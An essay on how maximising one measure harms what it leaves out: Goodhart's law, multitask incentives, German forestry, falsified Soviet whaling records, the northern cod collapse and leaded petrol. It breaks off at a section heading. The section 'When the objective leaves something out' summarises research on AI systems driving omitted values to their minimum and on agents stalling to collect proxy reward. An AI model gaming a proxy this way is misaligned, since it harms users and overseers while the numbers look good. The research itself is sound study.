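# Maximising output and engagement at the expense of nature and knowledge: historical cases and their lessons for governing technology

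## What goes wrong when one measure is maximised

Maximising output means running a forest, fishery, factory or farm to get as much as possible of one quantity, such as timber cut or fish landed. Industries have worked this way since the eighteenth century, and some of them damaged forests, fish stocks, air and water in doing so. Since the 2000s online platforms have pursued engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. Critics say the platforms degrade what people know, but the evidence is mixed. Both histories raise the questions of why pushing up one number should harm the things it leaves out, and what kind of rule can prevent that harm. Economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied the first question for about fifty years.

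### The basic terms

An ecological good is a condition of the living world that people depend on or value, such as a fish stock large enough to replace itself. An epistemic good is a condition that helps people form true beliefs, such as a local newspaper that checks its facts. Both kinds of good are hard to count, so people who manage them tend to track a proxy measure, an easily counted quantity that stands in for what they want. Tonnes of fish landed can serve as a proxy for the health of a fishery, and minutes watched for whether a video was worth watching.

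An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, when a mill burns cheap coal, soot lands on the neighbours' washing. A commons is a shared resource that use depletes and that is hard to keep people out of, such as an open fishing ground. Suppose ten boats of equal size share a fishing ground. A skipper who takes an extra tonne keeps the whole price but bears only about a tenth of the loss to future catches. The other nine boats bear the rest, which is an externality. This is why a fleet can fish out a stock that every skipper would like to preserve.

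### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes a target. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds, in a point quoted less often, that authorities want to show that they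 have met their targets, so they may overlook manipulation that they can see perfectly well.

The collapse can come about in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted them into four variants.

In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. If goal and noise follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score ten points above average on the measure will average only five points above on the goal. Some shortfall like this occurs with any inexact measure, but the damage is mild because, under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better result on average.

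In the *extremal* variant, people observed the link between measure and goal under ordinary conditions, but maximising the measure pushes the system outside them. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. Readings at the top of the scale then don't predict storm damage the way lower readings do. This variant is harder to anticipate because existing data don't show the change.

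In causal failures, the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A developer who uses a wind map to site turbines may build so many in one place that they slow the wind there. Scores on two school tests may correlate well until a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, which weakens the correlation. In the crudest case, a teacher can alter the grades, which raises them without teaching pupils anything.

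In *adversarial* cases, other people know about the measure and act on it for their own ends. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as possibly legendary. A better attested case is the target for emergency departments in English hospitals to deal with patients within four hours. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, which summarises Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on how hospitals met the target, hospitals drafted in extra emergency staff and cancelled scheduled operations during the measurement period. They also kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the limit, and redesignated trolleys in hallways as beds.

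The online essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant is not what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart was describing relationships that broke down once someone tried to use them for control, whereas regressional error is present from the start.

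Goodhart's law does not imply that every target backfires. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large (the tails of the error). A high score remains decent evidence of a good result when such gaps are rare, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from cases in which the measure is badly wrong.

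### Paying for one task out of two

Goodhart's law concerns the measure itself, while a model from labour economics describes how people working under it divide their effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A factory worker must produce goods and look after the machines. A teacher must drill basic skills and encourage curiosity, but standardised tests measure only the basic skills. If the worker's fatigue depends on total effort, however it is split between tasks, then tying pay more closely to the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

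An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A worker divides 10 units of effort between output *q* and care of the machines *c*, and welfare is 2√*q* + 2√*c*, so each further unit spent on a task adds less to welfare than the one before.

| Effort on output | Effort on care | Value of output | Value of care | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
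| 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |

Welfare is highest, at 8.94, when the worker splits 10 units of effort evenly between output and care. If the employer pays for output alone, the worker moves all 10 units there, and welfare falls to 6.32, a loss of 29 per cent. The value of output meanwhile rises from 4.47 to 6.32, so an employer who looks only at output sees a success. Most of the harm comes from the last unit moved away from care, which lowers welfare by 1.68, while the first four together lower it by 0.94. Even if stronger pay made people work harder, total effort would have to double, to 20 units, to bring welfare back to 8.94, and that ignores the burden of the extra work on the worker.

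Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists. Their proof uses a building contractor whose job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, which nobody can measure. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to drop both altogether. On a flat fee, the contractor does not mind how the time is divided and will follow the client's wishes.

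That proof holds only if the contractor is willing to do a fair amount of work for a flat fee, without a bonus. The result is also weaker when doing one task makes the other easier. If drilling basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, for example, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger.

The model suggests other remedies besides flat pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and pay only the first by results, or restrict competing activities when rewarding the desired one is impractical. Strong incentives for output also do less harm when workers own their machines, because they then bear the cost of neglecting them. Holmström and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had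 no explicit incentive pay. This pattern fits the model, but it could have other explanations. Holmström shared the 2016 economics prize for his work on contracts, and according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), the multitask model changed how economists think about pay and job design.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when a machine maximises a measure and nobody corrects it. In the paper's model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility, or overall satisfaction, rises with each. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a proxy that refers to only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and the machine raises that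 proxy step by step towards its maximum.

Their first result is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the machine can trade a little of it for more of something that the proxy counts. Welfare can still rise overall. In the factory example, care ends at zero and welfare at 6.32, which would be an improvement for a neglected workshop that had started with one unit of effort on each task and a welfare of 4.

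The main theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind is certain to end at or below that level, provided that two things hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. A sufficient condition, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, is that each one yields less and less value for the resources it takes up, with the yield shrinking towards nothing.
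- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things become bad enough before it bottoms out. How low the floor must be depends on the level chosen.

Compactness is also necessary. Where it fails, a machine could maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. The theorem holds whatever search method the machine uses, but it assumes that the machine maximises the proxy fully and that nobody changes the proxy meanwhile. The condition about floors is especially important in actual cases, because how far the omitted thing can fall limits the loss.

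Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out, and the system ends with about 7.1 of each measured attribute and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The proportional loss is the same as in the factory. Total value rises at first, then levels off and drops, so early results would have encouraged the designers. The numbers are illustrative and do not measure what ranking by engagement has done on any real platform.

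The paper also describes two remedies. The first is to prevent the machine from altering the omitted attributes, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers whatever people currently care about most. Revision works only if the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if people can see the state of the omitted attributes, since otherwise they cannot know when to revise.

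Besides omitting something that matters, a measure can go dangerously wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which the proxy reward is correct everywhere except in one intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. The best policy under that proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, because an agent that reaches the goal is then sent back to an ordinary state for a very long time, where it receives much less reward than in the intermediate state.

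### Three failures and their remedies

In all these models, someone pursues a number and something valuable is harmed. Three different faults can cause this, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The factory example can illustrate all three.

**The measure is wrong.** An owner pays workers by the piece, and the machines wear out. The owner bears the loss and so has every reason to act after noticing it. The remedies are the ones Holmstrom and Milgrom propose, plus revising the measure.

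**The harm falls on others.** A factory tips used solvent into a river, and a village downstream loses its fish. The owner's accounts may be accurate, and neither better measurement inside the factory nor telling the owner about the fish would change the incentive. It helps to change who pays or what the law allows, through a charge on each barrel, a limit, a ban, or a right for the villagers to sue. In a commons such as a fishery, the equivalents are catch limits and exclusive rights to fish.

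**The damage is unknown or concealed.** Perhaps nobody has tested the solvent, or the owner has tested it and hidden the results. Either way, a legislature can't set a sensible charge. If the damage is unknown, research and monitoring are needed, and sometimes the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is conclusive. Dealing with concealment requires duties to disclose, tests by outsiders and penalties for hiding results.

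Real cases mix the three faults. In a fishery such as the Newfoundland cod fishery, which collapsed, a faulty estimate of the stock and a race between boats can reinforce each other. Much of the argument about engagement ranking is over which fault is present. A platform that wants to keep its users has some reason to look for a better measure if they regret the hours they spend on it, but much less reason if the harm falls on people who never open the app. If only the platform's staff can see the data, outsiders may be unable to tell which is happening.

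## Forests, whales and fish managed for maximum harvest, 1760s to the 2020s

### Counting timber in German forests

State foresters in eighteenth-century Germany were among the first officials to manage a living resource by calculation. The rulers of Prussia, Saxony and many smaller states drew income from timber and feared a shortage. In the 1760s the Saxon forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through the woods in a line, each carrying a counted stock of nails, with a different colour for each size of tree. They tapped a matching nail into every tree they passed, and the forester subtracted the leftover nails from the original stock to get the number of trees of each size. Later foresters felled sample trees, calculated their volume from the geometry of solids such as the cone, and drew up tables of how much wood a hectare should hold at each age.

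Such tables let a forester choose the rotation, the number of years between planting and felling. Suppose a hectare of spruce holds 300 cubic metres of wood after 60 years, 500 after 80, 600 after 100 and 660 after 120 (the figures are invented). Average growth is then 5, 6.25, 6 and 5.5 cubic metres a year, so felling at 80 years gives the most wood in the long run of these four ages. A forest of 800 hectares, split into 80 equal plots with one for each year of age, then supplies 5,000 cubic metres a year. This is its maximum sustainable yield, the largest cut that it can in theory replace every year. The figure holds only if each plot grows as well after replanting as it did before.

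The method suited trees of one species and one age, because a single table could then describe a whole plot. Over the nineteenth century foresters replaced much mixed woodland with stands of Norway spruce or Scots pine. The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with this example. In his reading, officials saw the forest as timber revenue and ignored the fodder, fruit, thatch and medicinal plants that villagers took from it, along with the soil life that kept it fertile. The first planted generation grew very well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Problems appeared in the second generation, about a century after the first planting.

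Scott based his account of the decline in growth on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly lowered a site by one or two quality grades, a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent. In 1923, Eilhard Wiedemann had already documented falling growth in spruce stands at low and middle elevations in the Saxon state forests.

Historians and foresters dispute parts of this account. Joachim Radkau has argued since the 1980s that officials exaggerated the wood shortage that the reforms addressed. Foresters point out that much of the planting was on heath and on woodland that grazing had already exhausted, where spruce and pine survived but oak and beech often failed. The plantations were an improvement on that land. The profession was also less uniform than Scott suggests. Wilhelm Pfeil, who ran the Prussian forestry academy, taught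 that local conditions override general rules, and Karl Gayer published a case for mixed forest in 1886. Scott also applies the word *Waldsterben* ("forest death") to the failing plantations, although it came into general use only in the early 1980s, for damage that scientists linked to air pollution.

Long-term measurements don't show a general decline either. Pretzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, used the region's oldest experimental plots and found that spruce and beech stands were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960. They attributed this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, so soil under pure spruce may still have deteriorated in places. The stronger argument against single-species stands is now that they are vulnerable to sudden, large losses, which yield tables compiled in ordinary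 decades did not account for. Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) estimated from satellite images that Germany lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover, nearly 5 per cent of its forest, between January 2018 and April 2021. Drought and bark beetles caused most of the damage, and spruce suffered worst.

### Soviet whaling and the gross output target

German foresters counted a product that people wanted to buy, but the Soviet planning system judged its whaling fleets by gross output, the calculated weight of the whales they killed, even when the carcasses were too rotten to process. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, attribute this to administrative convenience, because the fisheries ministry reviewed whaling and fishing together and used one system for both. Using gross output made little difference for fish, because the whole catch weighs about as much as the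 processed product, but whalers threw away much or most of each whale.

Crews that met the target received a bonus of 25 per cent of salary, rising to 60 per cent if they beat it by a fifth. The higher bonus seems to have been rare, since only one fleet earned it in the reports the researchers examined. Planners often set the next target at or near what the fleet had just achieved. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced about 141,900. The following season its target was 138,150 tonnes, and it produced about 154,000. After a good year, the crew therefore had to kill more whales to earn the same bonus, and captains who fell short risked demotion.

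The claim that nobody needed the whales is less certain than the usual accounts suggest. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* concludes that the Soviet Union had little real demand for whale products. It draws on a memoir by Alfred Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, who wrote that Soviet ships used barely 30 per cent of each whale, while the Japanese used 90 per cent. The waste is well attested, but Ivashchenko and Clapham write in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that, judging from internal reports, the large fleets appear to have made a profit until the end of the 1960s, though at prices the state set.

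The Soviet Union had signed the 1946 whaling convention, whose members set catch limits and protected certain species through the International Whaling Commission. Soviet fleets soon had to break these rules to meet the plan. Inspectors aboard the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet reported in 1966 that 73.1 per cent of its catch broke the rules and that the fleet had still missed its target. The inspectors received the same bonuses as the whalers. At the end of each season, an officer known as the engineer of whaling took charge of falsifying the figures for the international statistics bureau, while the true records stayed secret.

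Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. The extent of the deception varied by species.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Antarctic sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| North Pacific sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |
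| All Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The two regional totals for whales killed add up to 532,513. The slightly higher headline figure is consistent with using the North Pacific total of 195,783 from Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, which includes an estimate for years without true catch data for sperm whales. The table shows more fin whales reported than killed, probably because fleets inflated the numbers for legal species to make their overall catch look credible.

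False data also misled the regulators. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, whose numbers were already badly depleted. In the south, the humpback population crashed, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales.

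Soviet scientists had seen the damage and warned the ministry. According to Pacific Standard, one told the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, and Ishkov replied that grandchildren could not remove him from his job. A better production measure would have reduced the waste, but it would not have given Ishkov or the captains a reason to spare whales that other countries could catch. Officials made the usual argument for overusing a commons, telling doubters that a foreign fleet would kill any whale the Soviets left.

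Large-scale unrestricted catches ended in 1972, when the commission introduced international observers, which the Soviet Union had resisted for years. Some falsification continued, and the observers may not have been the only reason the large catches ended, because far fewer whales were left by then. The full deception became public only after the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov disclosed it at a conference in 1993. Much of the corrected record depends on more than 57,000 individual catch forms that another biologist, Dmitri Tormosov, kept even though the rules required him to burn them. He stored them for a time in his potato cellar.

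### How maximum sustainable yield works

The sustained cut that foresters read off a table has a counterpart in fisheries, where scientists calculate it from a model of population growth. In the simplest version, *B* is the weight of fish in the sea, *K* is the weight the sea can support without fishing, *r* is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of food, and *H* is the yearly catch:

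d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *H*

The first part, *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*), is surplus growth, the amount the stock would grow in a year without fishing. It is low when there are few fish to breed and when the stock is near its natural size, *K*. Its slope with respect to *B*, *r*(1 − 2*B*/*K*), is zero at *B* = *K*/2, where the surplus peaks at *rK*/4. A manager who wants the most fish every year should thin the stock to half its natural size and catch *rK*/4 a year.

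With *r* = 0.2 and *K* = 1,000,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable catch is 50,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 500,000 tonnes. The outcome of a fixed catch near that level depends on small differences.

| Yearly catch | Steady states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tonnes | About 724,000 and 276,000 tonnes | The stock settles at the higher level unless it falls below the lower one |
| 50,000 tonnes | 500,000 tonnes | A larger stock shrinks to this level, and a smaller one dies out |
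| 55,000 tonnes | None | The stock dies out from any starting point |

With an annual catch of 55,000 tonnes, setting growth equal to catch gives *B*² − 1,000,000*B* + 275,000,000,000 = 0, which has no real solution, so the catch exceeds growth by at least 5,000 tonnes every year. Starting from an unfished stock, the model fishery lasts about 80 years. For about 36 of those years, the stock is between 600,000 and 400,000 tonnes and shrinks by only 5,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. The last 200,000 tonnes disappear in under six years. A survey with ordinary errors could easily miss the trend until late in the decline.

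Managers also have to know *r*. If its true value is 0.18, the maximum is 45,000 tonnes, and the supposedly sustainable catch of 50,000 wipes out the stock. Taking a fixed share of the fish is safer than taking a fixed tonnage, because the catch then falls when the stock does. In this model, a yearly harvest rate of 10 per cent returns the population to 500,000 tonnes, whether it starts above or below that level. But that requires an estimate of the stock every year. If managers believe there are twice as many fish as there are, they take 20 per cent when they mean to take 10, and the population declines towards zero.

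### Northern cod

Canada's managers made an error of this kind with northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Landings peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The fishery declined through the 1970s, recovered briefly in the 1980s and collapsed in the early 1990s. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) argue that optimistic assessments can lead to overfishing both by allowing quotas that are too high and by encouraging the industry to build too many boats.

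The trawlers' catch rate was one source of optimism. Trawler captains look for dense shoals, and cod kept gathering in them as the population shrank, so catch per hour did not fall in step with the number of fish, as it would have if boats had searched at random. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, hauls of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent of the total until 1992 and then dropped to none. The paper attributes this to a small, roughly constant number of dense groups that drew in fish from the thinner areas around them. A trawler moving between these groups could keep making good catches almost until the stock collapsed.

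In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, inshore fishers, by contrast, reported that their catch rates fell by 40 per cent in fixed traps and 75 per cent in gillnets over the 12 years before the closure, even though they had switched to finer mesh and left their nets out longer. The exact size of these declines is uncertain because the figures rely on fishers' own reports, but the direction is consistent with a shrinking stock.

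The importance of the trawler data is disputed. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the population from research surveys alone. He found that commercial catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but saw no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Managers relying only on surveys might still have been too optimistic, because cod moved south in these years. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that fishery, acoustic and trawl survey measures all rose in the south while the stock as a whole declined.

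Most of these studies attribute the collapse mainly to fishing. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found that fishing mortality rose as the populations fell, and that the few remaining spawners could still produce plenty of young. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) also favour overfishing but allow that cold water may have concentrated the cod and made them easier to catch. The department's 2026 assessment attributes more of the decline to the environment. It links the wider collapse of the ecosystem to extreme cold as well as overfishing, and estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, only about 8 per cent of the older fish would survive a year even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991.

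Canada closed the commercial northern cod fishery in 1992. Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), a summary of a newspaper story, puts the jobs lost at 30,000. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years, but the moratorium stayed in place until 2024. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* lists commercial quotas of 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

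The department now estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 per cent range of 423,000 to 696,000, up from 284,000 in 2022. It gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", which begins at 80 per cent of the spawning stock that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Below 40 per cent, the stock is in the "critical zone". Those thresholds come from a model, and recent assessments have revised them downwards. The 2024 reopening followed one such revision, although the estimated stock had been broadly stable since 2016. The department's scientists write that the stock's status has tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone". They have also dropped tagging data from 2020 onwards because these conflicted with the surveys and reported catches, for reasons still unknown.

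Conservation groups think the new quota is too high. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) estimates total removals, including foreign and recreational catches, at more than 65,000 tonnes, and accuses Fisheries and Oceans Canada of shifting its benchmarks. Oceans North (2026) is also concerned. The department's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) defends the decision as a sustainable harvest of 12 per cent. The assessment's nearest projection, with removals of 64,301 tonnes a year, gives a 44 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 60 per cent chance that it will be in the healthy zone. Oceana's complaint about the benchmarks therefore has support from the department's own scientists, but the increase in fish since 2022 is large regardless of the thresholds.

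Neighbouring cod stocks have fared worse. In the northern Gulf of St Lawrence, where the stock remains in the critical zone, the government caps removals from all sources at 500 tonnes a year. The spawning stock off southwestern Nova Scotia is at 24 per cent of its critical threshold, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that the stock off Newfoundland's south coast is at its lowest recorded level, with no sign of recovery. Strict limits evidently do not restore cod stocks on a predictable schedule.

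### Larkin's criticism and the stocks that recovered

Well before the cod collapsed, biologists had doubted the wisdom of aiming for the maximum catch. In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), the Canadian fisheries scientist Peter Larkin argued that a run of poor spawning years can ruin a heavily fished population because it has few old fish. Boats also often catch several stocks together, and a rate that suits the average stock will destroy the slow breeders. A manager also cannot get the largest catch of a predator and of its prey at the same time. Newfoundland now faces this last problem, as the 2026 quota decisions allow boats to take 14,533 tonnes of capelin while the government tries to rebuild the cod that eat it.

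Larkin also objected that the largest catch is rarely the most valuable one. Fish are cheaper to find when there are more of them, so a fleet usually earns more by keeping the stock above *K*/2 and catching somewhat less. Many governments have since changed how they use the maximum-yield calculation. Under the 1995 United Nations agreement on fish stocks, managers should keep the fishing rate below a limit set no higher than the rate that would produce the maximum yield.

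Fisheries that scientists assess and governments control have generally done better than the cod story suggests. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, gathered trends for assessed stocks that supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached managers' proposed targets. Regions with less developed management had, on average, three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. The comparison is observational, and richer countries can afford both better science and stricter enforcement. Lower fishing pressure is still a plausible cause of recovery, because it leaves more fish to breed.

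A later review by the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, published in 2025 and covering 2,570 stocks, classed 64.5 per cent as fished within sustainable levels and 35.5 per cent as overfished. The sustainable share was 92.7 per cent in the northeast Pacific but only 35.1 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared successive assessments of 230 fisheries and found that early estimates for overfished stocks tended to be too high. Some reported recoveries disappeared when scientists re-estimated the same years with later data. The good results for closely managed fisheries probably still hold where stocks are large and surveys frequent, but first estimates deserve least trust for depleted stocks that have just begun to rise, like northern cod in 2024.

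## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

From the 1920s, oil companies added tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to petrol so that engines could run at higher compression. Lead from exhausts ended up in air, soil and blood, but this pollution did not reduce the companies' sales in the way that overfishing eventually reduces a fleet's catch. The United States did not ban the additive in road fuel until 1996, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021.

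### Engine knock and the choice of lead

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights the mixture, and the hot gas pushes the piston. The more the engine compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from the same fuel. In the textbook cycle, which ignores friction and lost heat, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes work is 1 − 1/*r*⁰·⁴, where *r* is the volume of the gas before compression divided by its volume after. Raising *r* from 4 to 8 raises that share from 43 to 56 per cent, which gives about a third more work from each litre. Real engines achieve much less, but they also gain from higher compression. Knock limits how far compression can go, because part of the mixture explodes by itself before the flame reaches it, which wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

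Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, and his engineer Thomas Midgley searched from 1916 to 1921 for an additive that prevented engine knock. On 9 December 1921 their laboratory found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, costing about a penny, prevented knock in a gallon of petrol.

Engineers already knew of alternatives to tetraethyl lead. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company papers and is critical of the industry, reports that a petrol blend containing 10 to 20 per cent ethanol suppressed knock just as well. So did benzol, a fuel made mostly of benzene, which is itself poisonous. Midgley wrote in 1922 that engineers had known for some time that both reduced knock. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that, so far as scientists knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material available for this purpose.

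Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say that refiners chose lead because it was cheaper than ethanol and people were ignorant of its dangers. The cost explanation is partly right. Ford reported in 1925 that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce, so the alcohol in a gallon of 10 per cent blend would have cost one or two cents and replaced a tenth of a gallon of petrol. At those prices, lead saved motorists little. Supply was a bigger obstacle. Midgley calculated in 1923 that his company could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year, which implies national sales of about 6 billion gallons. A 10 per cent blend would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol a year, and it is uncertain whether distillers could have made that much at Ford's price. Midgley's calculation also shows how much General Motors stood to earn from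 its own additive.

The companies, at least, had been warned about tetraethyl lead before they sold leaded petrol. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for years, told them it was "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked in 1922 whether leaded petrol might be a serious menace to health, Midgley replied that he and his colleagues had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

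### The deaths of 1924 and the Kehoe rule

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in August 1924 to sell the additive. In October, workers making it at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to have convulsions and delusions, and some snatched at imaginary winged insects. Five died within a week, though Kovarik elsewhere gives the toll as seven. Others had already died at plants in Dayton and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters, sniffed the bottle for a minute and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions.

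The next day the US Bureau of Mines published a reassuring study of animals that had breathed exhaust from leaded petrol. General Motors had funded the work under a contract that let it control the results and the date of their release. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and not let lead dust build up.

The Public Health Service held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, which more than 100 people attended. The organisers had expected it to last four or five days but, according to a newspaper report of the time, cut it to one after deciding not to hear claims about safer additives. Frank Howard of Standard Oil told the meeting that his industry would not give up "a gift from heaven" because of a possible hazard. A month earlier, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning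 would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed (reprinted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

A committee of six medical experts then had about seven months to investigate. It reviewed tests on garage and filling-station workers, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. For the exposure of the general public, one member made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. That could be true only of a fairly new engine, because deposits cannot build up for ever, and afterwards nearly all the lead must come out. When the Public Health Service sampled the air of three cities in 1961, it found 1.4 to 25 micrograms,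 or 70 to 1,250 times the estimate. (Kovarik's article prints milligrams, evidently a slip.)

In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might be more dangerous than anything it had studied and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Independent research then stalled for about 40 years.

Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, also taught physiology at the University of Cincinnati and directed its Kettering Laboratory. He held that companies could keep selling leaded petrol until somebody proved that it harmed the public, a position known as the Kehoe rule. Such a rule can work if independent scientists are looking for the proof, but the companies that stood to lose from it funded nearly all the research.

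Kehoe argued that everyone has always had lead in the body, that the body gets rid of what it takes in, and that below a certain threshold lead does no harm. He had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. He set the threshold at the level where a doctor could see symptoms, 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

### Patterson's background levels and Needleman's teeth

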